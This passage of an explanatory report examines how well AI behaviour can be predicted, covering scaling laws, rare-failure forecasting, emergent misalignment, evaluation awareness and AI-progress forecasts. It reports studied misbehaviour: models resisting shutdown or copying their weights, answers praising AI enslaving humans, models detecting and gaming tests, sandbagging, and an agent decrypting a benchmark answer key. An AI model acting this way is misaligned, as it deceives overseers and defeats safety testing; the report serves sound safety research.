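where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. Equal players have an expected score of 0.5. With a 400-point advantage the expected score is 1/1.1, or about 0.91, and with 800 points it is 1/1.01, or about 0.99. An onlooker who doesn't know how the pieces move can look up two ratings and forecast that the stronger player will take about 99 points from 100 games. The same onlooker has almost no chance of guessing the moves. If there are about 30 legal moves in each position, the chance of guessing 40 of them in a row is roughly one in 10^59. Kasparov says in Conversations with Tyler's *Garry Kasparov on AI, Chess, and the Future of Creativity* that top players no longer play machines because "you know the outcome".

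The ratings come from past games, all played under the same rules. The forecast therefore extrapolates from a track record, which a new AI system doing an unfamiliar job doesn't have.

### Knowing the goal

In Yudkowsky's essay *Belief in Intelligence*, a friend drives him to the airport through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. This requires knowing that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get there, and knows the city. A reader points out in a comment that this is ordinary control theory. Someone who sets a thermostat to 20 degrees can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on.

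The forecast gets much worse when the goal is uncertain. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the stronger chess player has taken a bribe to lose, which they can always do by resigning. With an 800-point advantage, the expected score falls from 0.99 to 0.9 × 0.99, or about 0.89. The expected score can't exceed 0.9, however large the advantage. More skill makes the player more likely to get the result they want, but it doesn't help an onlooker work out which result that is.

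Developers of AI systems can't be sure what goals a system has, because training can produce goals that nobody chose. People who forecast catastrophe face the same uncertainty. According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), those who expect an out-of-control superintelligence to be incompatible with human life consider it impossible to predict precisely how events would unfold. It is coherent to be confident of the outcome without knowing the steps that lead to it, but that confidence depends on what they assume about the system's goals.

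Bostrom (2012) argues in *The Superintelligent Will* that people can make some predictions about an agent without knowing its goal. An agent with almost any long-term goal has a reason to keep running and to keep that goal unchanged, because both make the goal more likely to be achieved. Bostrom thinks this kind of prediction becomes more useful as agents become more intelligent, because they get better at recognising such reasons. He allows exceptions, such as an agent that changes its goal so that others will trust it to keep a bargain. If he is right, people can predict that a superintelligence may resist being switched off, even if they don't know its goals.

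Knowing a system's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do in a new situation. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes a hypothetical medical AI that chooses between treatments A and B. It aims for the best average outcome and knows exactly how well each treatment works for its current patients. Its owners want to use it for people who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. The AI could have learned either of two models of cause and effect, both of which fit all the existing data. Under one, A would succeed in 20% of the new patients and B in 80%. Under the other, A would succeed in 80% and B in 40%. The AI's choice depends on which model it has, and no amount of watching it treat its current patients can reveal which one.

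### Ways around the proof

In his proof, Yampolskiy infers that anyone who can predict a system's decisions is as smart as the system, but this inference fails if the predictor has help. Someone who has a copy of the software can run it first and see what it does. *Generative Models as a Complex Systems Science* (2023) points out that language models suit this unusually well, because researchers can record a model's state exactly, which they can't do with a human brain. *AI and World Models* (2026) objects that many networks use random numbers, so the same input can give different outputs. Developers can often get around this by saving the random numbers and reusing them.

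It's much harder to give the copy the same inputs. An agent's tenth step may depend on what a website returned at the ninth, so a faithful rehearsal must include the website, and perhaps the people who run it. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) adds that large deployments create situations that have never existed before, and agents that expect a prediction may adapt to it. A rehearsal with one copy can't show how thousands of agents and their users will respond to one another.

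Extra time might also make up for lower intelligence in predicting what a system will do. Vinge distinguishes a mind that is merely faster than a human one from a mind that is better in kind, and asks whether running a dog's mind at high speed for a thousand years would produce any human insight. Unlike a dog, a person can follow written instructions, and so could in principle predict an AI's output by working through its program by hand. For a model with 100 billion weights, producing one word or part of a word takes roughly 200 billion arithmetic operations. At one operation per second, this would take a person more than 6,000 years, and they would then know the output but not the reason for it.

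People can also wait for the system to propose an action and then check it. Checking an answer is often far easier than finding one. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes some work, but anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. A company could require an agent to submit its plan for approval, so nobody would need to predict the plan.

Human review works when there is a clear test of a good answer. A plan to shorten hospital waiting times has no such test, and its worst effects may appear only after months. Yampolskiy cites a stronger worry, that an advanced system may know facts people don't and use strategies they couldn't recognise as successful even if shown them in advance. Reviewers could reject every plan they don't understand, but that would lose as much work as an over-strict monitor does.

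People could also check a system's design instead of each action. Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* says that an agent building a successor has to approve its design without knowing exactly what the successor will do. Deep Blue's programmers couldn't predict its exact moves, but they could justify their confidence in the program by explaining how it searched for them. Developers of neural networks have much less basis for confidence, because they can't yet read a network's goals from its weights.

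### Predicting what a system will not do

A beginner can't imagine everything a strong chess program might do on the board, but knows that it won't reach out and knock the board over (Yudkowsky, 2015, *Cognitive uncontainability*). The beginner can predict this limit on the program's behaviour without any insight into chess, because the program has no arm.

The laws of physics limit what any system can do, however intelligent it is. Yampolskiy quotes the physicist Michael Nielsen, who thinks people can use these laws to rule out some possibilities even in a world dominated by AI. These limits are reliable, but they rule out almost none of the disasters that people worry about.

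Bellot and colleagues define predictability more precisely. They call a system weakly predictable in a new situation if an observer can prove that it will avoid at least one of the available actions, and strongly predictable if the observer can rule out all but one. Weak predictability is enough for a safety guarantee if the actions ruled out are the unsafe ones. Their theorem gives the exact condition under which past behaviour makes a system weakly predictable, and this condition is more likely to hold if the new circumstances were common in the old data. In the medical example, they can't rule out either treatment. The theorem also assumes that the system is competent and chooses the best action for a known measure of success, which is generous for today's agents.

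Engineers can avoid relying on a system's past behaviour by limiting what it is able to do, for example with a sandbox or a payment limit. To do this, they need to know every way the system can affect the world. That is harder for an agent with a command line, which can write new software, than for a chess program, which only sends moves to a board.

### Processes without shortcuts

Some arguments for unpredictability rely on computational irreducibility, an idea from the physicist Stephen Wolfram. Suppose a coin shows heads and someone turns it over once a minute. Anyone can tell that it will show heads after 100 minutes without following each turn, because 100 is even. An irreducible process has no such shortcut, so the only way to learn its state after *n* steps is to go through every step.

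Wolfram's main examples are cellular automata, such as a row of black and white cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next colour from its current colour and those of its neighbours. Some of these simple rules produce patterns that nobody knows a shortcut for predicting. *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability* (2011) raises the question of whether no shortcut exists or people just haven't found one.

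Yampolskiy overstates the standing of irreducibility when he lists it among "well-known impossibility results". *Unpredictability and Computational Irreducibility* (Zwirn and Delahaye, 2011) reports that Wolfram conjectured that most systems have no shortcut, and *Free agency and determinism* (2021) notes that he gave no exact formal definition. Zwirn and Delahaye supply one and prove that if a process meets it, no computation can reach the *n*th state faster than simulating the process. Their proof doesn't show which real systems are irreducible.

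They also point out that the question makes sense only for an endless series of cases, because the fastest program for any single finite computation is one that already contains the answer and prints it. A model's reply to one prompt is a finite computation, so irreducibility in this sense doesn't apply to it directly.

*AI and World Models* claims that the only way to predict a large neural network's behaviour on particular inputs is to run it. This may well be true of exact outputs, but the paper gives no proof, and none of the work on irreducibility establishes it for AI systems. Approximate shortcuts do exist. Developers often train a small model to imitate a large one, and the small model reproduces many of the large model's answers with much less computation.

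Irreducibility in the details also doesn't prevent prediction of the whole. Yampolskiy himself cites work by Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld, who found that some irreducible processes become predictable when described more coarsely. An engineer can predict the pressure in a gas cylinder without following any molecule. Safety is harder to predict than pressure because a single command from an agent can delete a database, whereas pressure averages over so many collisions that no single one matters.

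In *Dual Computational Horizons*, Ganguly (2025) proves a different limit, that no algorithmic agent can verify in every case how far ahead its predictions will hold. Like the halting-problem results, this rules out a universal method but not checks in particular cases.

### The predictions that safety needs

Yampolskiy concludes that unpredictability makes "100% safe AI an impossibility", though he thinks people can still aim for safer AI. The conclusion doesn't follow. No human can reliably predict the moves of a modern chess program, but on a computer that does nothing else, the program is about as safe as software can be. The argument rules out only an unaided person predicting every decision of a system that is better than they are at the task. Safety engineers rarely need to do that. A passenger in a self-driving car needs to know that it will stop when told to and won't drive into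 a crowd, but doesn't need to know which lanes it will choose.

In a later interview, which *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks down into premises, Yampolskiy puts more weight on whether such limits can last. He compares permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because the most complex software ever written would have to run without a bug for a century or more. He adds that a system able to modify itself could store parts of its code elsewhere, where no guarantee about the original code would cover them. This argument is better than the proof because it concerns predictions that safety depends on. It is strongest against guarantees about the AI's own code. An outside limit such as a sandbox can block the copying of code, but it too has to withstand years of attempts to get around it by a system that may be better at finding gaps than the sandbox's builders.

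## How well can a model's abilities and behaviour be forecast before release?

Before training a new model, developers can forecast quite accurately how well it will predict text. They are much worse at forecasting which tasks it will be able to do, or how it will behave once millions of people use it. To decide whether to release it, they rely heavily on tests. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all tie release and safeguard decisions to risk thresholds, and use evaluations to judge where a model stands relative to those thresholds.

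### Scaling laws

During pre-training, developers track a model's errors with a number called the loss. The model gives every possible next word a probability, and the loss is the average of −ln *q*, where *q* is the probability it gave to the word that came next. A model that always gives the right word a probability of 0.25 has a loss of 1.39. With a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and with a probability of 1 it is zero.

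In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues popularised the finding that loss falls along a smooth curve as models grow, and they named such curves scaling laws. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues refined the method in 2022. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) gives the form that most researchers now use:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *e* + *a*/*N*^α + *b*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of weights in the model and *D* is the amount of training data. The other letters are constants that researchers estimate from the results of smaller models. The two fractions are power laws, so multiplying *N* or *D* by a given factor always shrinks its fraction by the same proportion. If α is 0.3, for example, making the model ten times larger halves the error due to its limited size, and halving that error again takes another tenfold increase. The constant *e* is the error that would remain however large the model and its training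 data were, because nobody could predict every word that people write.

A developer can therefore train a few small models, fit the curve and read off the loss of a model that would cost far more. But the loss averages over all kinds of text, so it can hide a large gain in one ability. Suppose one word in 100,000 is the answer to a long multiplication, and a model raises the probability it gives the right answer from 0.001 to 1. That would lower the loss by only 0.00007, too little to notice on the curve. A 2023 hypothesis by Eric Michaud and colleagues, which *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) summarises, holds that models learn separate skills one by one, the most frequently useful first, and that the smooth curve is the sum of a great many such small jumps.

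### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities". *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, by their definition, models do no better than chance on a task up to a certain scale, and well above chance beyond it. Their appendix lists 137 of these abilities, according to *Emergence* (2025), a survey of the concept across the sciences. If abilities do arise this way, tests on a small model don't show what a larger one will be able to do.

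Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Suppose a task has ten steps, the model gets each step right with probability *p*, and an answer counts only if every step is right. If the steps are independent, the expected score is *p*^10. At *p* = 0.5 the model completes about one task in a thousand, so it will most likely score zero on a test of 100 tasks. At 0.8 the expected score is 0.11, at 0.9 it is 0.35, and at 0.95 it is 0.60. Someone who saw only the scores would think the ability had appeared suddenly, although accuracy per step had been rising all along. Schaeffer and colleagues presented evidence that the claimed jumps disappear when researchers use a continuous measure or collect more data.

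This explains the jumps, but it doesn't make them harmless. Nine correct steps of a ten-step cyberattack may achieve nothing, so testers need to know whether a model can complete all ten. The explanation is reassuring only if they can measure the smooth quantity and use it to predict when the jump will come. They could if success always followed *p*^10, but prediction is more difficult in real tasks, where some steps are harder than others, one mistake makes the next more likely, and an agent may notice an error and go back to fix it.

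Research since then has improved the forecasts without making them dependable. Krajewski and colleagues found in 2025 that accuracy on a task often follows a simple power law in the amount of computation when researchers train all their models in the same controlled way. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) describes this result but adds that the trend frequently breaks for models trained under realistic conditions, because developers use different data and methods, scores are noisy, and some abilities still jump. One remedy is to forecast the loss first and then the task score from the loss. Another is to forecast only groups of tasks that turn out to be predictable, but this doesn't help if the dangerous ability is in another group. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* replaces the fixed formula with a neural network that uses more information than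 computation and loss, but it still describes the reliable prediction of task performance as an open challenge.

 An ability that no smaller model has shown leaves forecasters with no earlier scores to extend.

### Failures too rare to show up in tests

Once a model exists, developers can test it directly, but they can run only a tiny number of tests compared with the number of times people will use it. If a model gets through 10,000 test prompts without a failure, then by the 3/*n* rule of thumb, developers can be 95% confident that it fails no more than about 3 times in 10,000. A failure rate at that limit would still mean about 300,000 failures in a billion uses.

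*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to learn more from tests in which a model never fails. Models choose their words partly at random, so a prompt the model refuses today might produce dangerous instructions once in 50,000 attempts. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability. They measure it for each test prompt instead of just recording a pass or a fail, which shows how close each prompt came to producing a harmful answer.

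Most of the risk comes from the few worst prompts, and the highest elicitation probability rises in a regular way as the number of prompts grows. If *p* is the elicitation probability and ψ = −ln(−ln *p*), the highest ψ expected among *n* prompts rises roughly linearly with ln *n*. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten worst prompts in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts. Engineers use the same branch of statistics, extreme value theory, to estimate the height of a once-in-a-century flood from a few decades of records.

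Each time the set of prompts gets ten times larger, the number of zeros in the worst prompt's odds of success shrinks by a constant proportion. Suppose the worst of 100 prompts succeeds once in 1,000,000 attempts (six zeros), and the worst of 1,000 succeeds once in 10,000 (four zeros). The number of zeros has fallen by a third. Among 10,000 prompts it should fall by another third, to about 2.7, which means one success in roughly 460 attempts. Among 100,000 prompts, the worst should succeed about once in 60.

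Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time overall, and 86% of the time when they used 900 prompts to forecast 90,000. Underestimates are the dangerous errors, since they make a model look safer than it is. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores.

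The researchers also gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet many different system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a job such as sales or medical advice. The model then answered multiple-choice questions in which one option was to gain power, avoid going offline or copy its own weights elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability of a bad choice were off by an average of 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error was 0.14 on questions where no system prompt in the test had pushed that probability above 0.5, which are the questions where a developer most needs a forecast. The simpler method's average error on those questions was 0.18, so the advantage was small.

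Extrapolating from test prompts is probably the best available way to forecast rare failures, but it solves only part of the problem. Jones and colleagues forecast behaviour over at most a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested, because they needed to check the results. Going from 1,000 tests to a billion uses would mean extrapolating by a factor of a million. They also assume that real prompts resemble the test prompts, whereas an attacker will keep changing a prompt until it works. Finally, someone has to decide which behaviour to look for before its probability can be measured.

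### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned two models, GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, and got results they called surprising. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small, specialised set of examples. According to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*, this set consisted of 6,000 pieces of code with security holes that the answers didn't mention to the user. When the researchers asked about other subjects, such as what the models would do as ruler of the world, the models sometimes said that AI should enslave humans or gave dangerous advice.

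After training on insecure code, GPT-4o gave troubling answers to about 20% of non-coding questions, according to Kowatek's *Researchers puzzled by AI that praises Nazis after training on insecure code*, a repost of a news story. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect did not arise in control experiments where Betley and colleagues trained models on secure code, or on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. The effect therefore depended on the code's apparent purpose as well as its insecurity.

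Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI and also called it surprising. They produced it by training models on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance and other subjects. After training on bad advice about car maintenance, GPT-4o answered a request for quick ways to make money with suggestions that included robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, and it is also harder for a developer to spot in the training data.

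Wang and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the model. They split its internal activity into about 2.1 million features and searched for those that had become more active after the bad training. The feature with the largest influence was one they call the "toxic persona" feature. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models made bad answers rarer. A plausible explanation is that pre-training on human text had already given the model a representation of malicious characters, and that training on examples of an assistant giving bad answers made this representation more active. For the model trained on insecure code, 200 harmless training examples were enough to reverse the damage.

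Researchers discovered emergent misalignment by accident, but once they knew about it, they could make some useful predictions. Wang and colleagues found that the toxic persona feature sometimes gave warning of misalignment before any appeared in a model's sampled answers. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on a test question before fine-tuning could help predict how aligned its answer would be afterwards.

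It is still hard to predict how strong the effect will be in a given model. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that researchers at Imperial College London found that training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports produced misaligned answers more often than training on insecure code. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on these three subjects gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the original experiment on GPT-4o and found that deception rose by 23.1 percentage points, but it also cites a study in which training on insecure code had no effect on Qwen3-32B. It identifies model size as one predictor of susceptibility, whereas *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) compared eight models across 13 training sets and found no clear relationship with size.

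Some of the disagreement comes from how misalignment is measured. Another model usually grades the answers, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* points out that the measured rate depends on the grader, the cut-off score and the questions. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in this field, fine-tuned models on harmless but unusual preferences and still classified 4.5% and 5.9% of the coherent answers as misaligned. Another team had reported 4.0% after training on deliberately bad code. Rates of a few per cent are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned anything malicious, though rates of 20% or 30% are harder to dismiss.

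A model that gives few misaligned answers in testing may still be misaligned. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that common fixes can leave misalignment in place, so that it appears only when a prompt resembles the bad training data. GPT-4o, for instance, gave more misaligned answers to ordinary questions when the prompt also contained a template for a computer program. A tester who asked only the plain questions would have missed much of the misalignment.

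Checking the training data doesn't rule out such surprises either. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on the insecure code, then had it generate sequences of numbers. They removed every sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 911. Training on the remaining sequences could still make a model misaligned, although a person reading them would see only numbers.

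### When a model can tell that it is in a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. Evaluation awareness undermines that assumption. Suppose a model treats a share *t* of situations as tests, fails at a rate *f*₁ when it does and at a rate *f*₂ when it doesn't. Its overall failure rate is then

*t* × *f*₁ + (1 − *t*) × *f*₂.

If a model fails 0.1% of the time when it thinks it is being tested and 2% of the time otherwise, and it recognises 80% of tests, testers will measure a failure rate of 0.48%. If it also mistakes 10% of real situations for tests, its failure rate in use will be 1.81%, nearly four times as high. Running more tests would make the estimate of 0.48% more precise but would not bring it closer to the failure rate in use.

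*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models could tell tests from real use, using 413 records of tests and 333 of real conversations and coding sessions. A model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case, with ties counting as half. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect recognition 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored higher than its predecessors. A lab called Neo Research found that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American ones in a few months (Chow, 2026, *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*). The Chinese models included Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro (Constantin, 2026, *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*).

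The scores from Li and colleagues show what models can do when asked. In November 2026, OpenAI published a study of whether models mention being evaluated without prompting, and whether it affects what they do. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared six models in a test of whether they respect warnings and in similar situations from real use of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. Depending on the model, the written reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of cases from real use.

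All six models did worse in tests than in real cases, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points, although the usual worry is that models behave better when tested. Their inferences about the purpose of the test seem to explain part of this gap. When a model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, it succeeded 61.3% of the time. When it inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions planted in its material, it succeeded only 22.8% of the time, presumably because it treated the genuine warning as a trick. Hsu and Arnesen acknowledge that the test cases only approximately matched the real ones, and six models are a small sample.

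Other evidence suggests the opposite. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two of Anthropic's models in an environment designed to tempt them to cheat. Adding one line that identified the environment as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%, but cut the rate of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The author did the work in a couple of days and calls it very tentative. If the result holds, a test that Fable 5.2 recognises would make it look more honest than it is, whereas OpenAI's test made its models look less careful than they are. Testers therefore can't apply a standard correction, because they don't know in which direction a result is biased.

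cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes the system card for Mythos 5.2, the safety document that accompanies its release. Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity and had a second model assess whether awareness of a test had shaped an actual choice. The second model judged that it had in 43% of the audit records for Mythos 5.2, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects that the card gives little or no estimate of whether those choices made the model look better or worse, or by how much. The objection is fair, because readers need both estimates to judge how far to trust the card's other results.

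Some evidence also suggests that recognising a test has little effect on a model's behaviour. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) stresses that recognising a test is different from acting on it. It cites a 2025 study of 25 models in which context changed the rate of compliance with requests by more than 1% for only five, and a 2026 study that found little effect when models mentioned a test in their reasoning. These results suggest that a test can still be useful when a model recognises it. They are weaker evidence about the newest models, because Fable 5.2 and its immediate predecessor responded very differently to the same added line.

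What a model writes is not a reliable guide to whether it has detected a test. Li and colleagues point out that models without written reasoning mention tests in under 1% of cases, but don't clearly behave as if they were unaware of them. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic's risk report accepts that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. The report also discusses sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms. A model that did this on a test of dangerous abilities would appear safer than it is.

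Developers have tried to make tests more realistic by replaying anonymised conversations with real users. OpenAI warns, according to Infobae, that small inconsistencies in the simulated replies from tools can still reveal the test, and that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. OpenAI has also built tests from failures it observed while using a long-running agent, and found that models that improved on these tests behaved more safely in real use. Tests built from observed failures are probably a better guide than invented scenarios, but developers can build them only after a failure of that kind has occurred.

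Researchers can also change what happens inside the model. Li and colleagues cite several experiments in which researchers identified the internal signals that go with awareness of a test and suppressed them, and the model's safety-related behaviour changed. This supports the view that awareness can change behaviour. Suppressing the signals can also show how a model acts when it doesn't treat the situation as a test, provided the researchers have found all the relevant signals and haven't disturbed anything else.

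### Leaked answers, saturated tests and private data

Even if a model doesn't recognise that it is being tested, it may have memorised answers from its training data, so its score may overstate its ability. Suppose 30% of the questions on a test have leaked, and a model gets all of those right and half of the others. It scores 65%, but would score only 50% on new questions. Test designers increasingly keep their questions private for this reason, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

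An agent with internet access can also find the answers during the test. In early 2026 Anthropic ran Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a public benchmark of hard-to-find facts. The Hans India's *Claude AI Learns to Outsmart Its Own Tests, Raising Fresh Ethics Questions* reports that the model inferred from odd wording that a question came from a benchmark, identified which one, and found and decrypted the answer key. Its answer was correct, but it demonstrated skills other than the one the benchmark was supposed to measure.

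Tests also become less useful for forecasting as models approach the maximum score, a problem known as saturation. According to the Panel, the best scores on GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, rose from 36% in 2023 to around 95% in 2026, and those on the first three tiers of FrontierMath, a mathematics test, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026. On a test with 200 questions, a score of 95% has a margin of error of about three percentage points either way, so the test can hardly separate a very good model from a better one. If designers replace it with a harder test, forecasters lose the long run of comparable scores they need to extend a trend. Tests in which models carry out tasks in a working environment stay difficult for longer but cost much more to build than a list of questions.

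Developers also control most of the evidence. They largely design the safety evaluations of their own models, and government experts mainly receive the test data that companies choose to share, although the law requires some disclosures. The Panel contrasts this with medicines and aircraft, which undergo standardised independent assessment. Outsiders would need access to a model's internal activity to check whether it had recognised that it was being tested, and only the developer of a closed model can grant that access.

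## How accurate have forecasts of AI progress been, and can policy rest on them?

Forecasters have underestimated the pace of AI progress more often than they have overestimated it, but they have done both, sometimes in the same survey. The forecasts checked so far look at most a few years ahead. Policy debates often depend on forecasts for the next decade or later, which can't be checked yet.

### Forecasts against outcomes

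The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a regular survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with exceptional records in forecasting contests). In late 2025 it asked how well the best model would do in 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro Hard, a set of hard programming problems. The median expert predicted a score of 14%, rising to 33% by the end of 2030. FRI's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey, nearly five years early.

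The forecasting error looks smaller when counted in problems. A comment under the institute's post points out that the set had 15 problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts' forecast of 14% amounts to about two. The problems also change over time, so later models may score lower on a new set.

Still, forecasters have made this kind of error before. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews 38 questions from an earlier tournament on existential risk. Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI scores on tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, and the superforecasters were less accurate than the experts.

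A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task that it completes 80% of the time. In spring 2026, when the record was 1.5 hours, the panel forecast the longest horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The public's median forecast was already too low, and the other two would be right only if progress almost stopped for seven months.

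Another survey asked 421 people, most of them early in AI careers, to forecast the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results:

| Quantity | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research problems (human baseline = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |
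| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, tasks from hacking contests | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

These forecasters predicted most test scores well but were much worse at predicting AI's effects on the economy and public opinion. Although half of them expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, the forecasters underestimated revenue by almost half.

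Forecasters who expected such machines by 2030 were about as accurate over one year as those who expected them later, so a good one-year record is little help in deciding whose long-range forecast to trust. Two people can expect the same test scores next year and disagree completely about how much those scores matter.

The FRI panel's long-range forecasts are also very wide. The median expert gives an 80% chance that most panel members will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. FRI defines this as an AI system on sale that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional at nearly all useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, for at most five times the cost. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that about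 half of the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, so much of the spread would remain even if the experts agreed.

It also matters that the question is about what panel members will agree on rather than whether the event will happen. Comments under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* describe how the institute revised a report after readers found an error in how it had framed a question of this type.

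### A scenario graded by its own authors

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, published a scenario called AI 2027 in April 2025. In it, AI takes over all coding at a leading company in 2027 and becomes superintelligent within the year. The scenario included enough numbers for the group to grade it later, which is rare among forecasts of this kind.

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) concludes that progress on measurable quantities ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. *AI 2027* predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, however, exceeded the forecast of $18 billion a year, reaching about $20 billion.

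The grade depends a lot on how the group calculated it. Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories gives 75%. The time-horizon results were at 104% of the pace expected in one version of the forecast, but 66% of the pace in the version the group originally published, which contained a graphing error. By August 2026, the AI Futures Project put the overall pace at 70–90% after dropping some old predictions and adding new data.

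The group's forecasts of future milestones moved later during 2025. Then, in the first months of 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder is AI so useful that a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using it for coding. In November, Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quoted Kokotajlo as saying that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, seemed likely in 2027 "after all".

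Changing a forecast in response to evidence is good practice, but a median that moves by well over a year within a few months is a poor basis for a policy that takes several years to carry out. Since August, the group has also made its forecasts conditional on AI developing as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it down. If governments intervene and the milestones arrive later, the delay won't show that the forecasts were wrong.

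### How METR measures the time horizon

Many of these forecasts rely on the time horizon, which METR researchers proposed in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They paid skilled people to do a range of software tasks and recorded how long each took, then gave the same tasks to AI agents. For each model, they fitted a curve for the chance of success as tasks get longer. In simplified form,

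*P*(*t*) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

where *t* is the time a human needs, *h* is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and β determines how quickly success falls off. Suppose *h* is four hours and β is 1. The model would then succeed on 80% of one-hour tasks, but it would reach 99% only on tasks of about two and a half minutes. The horizon most often quoted, the one for 50% success, is therefore a long way from the reliability that adequate control would require.

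The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work unsupervised. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times come from people new to each task, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours, though someone who already knew the project might be much quicker.

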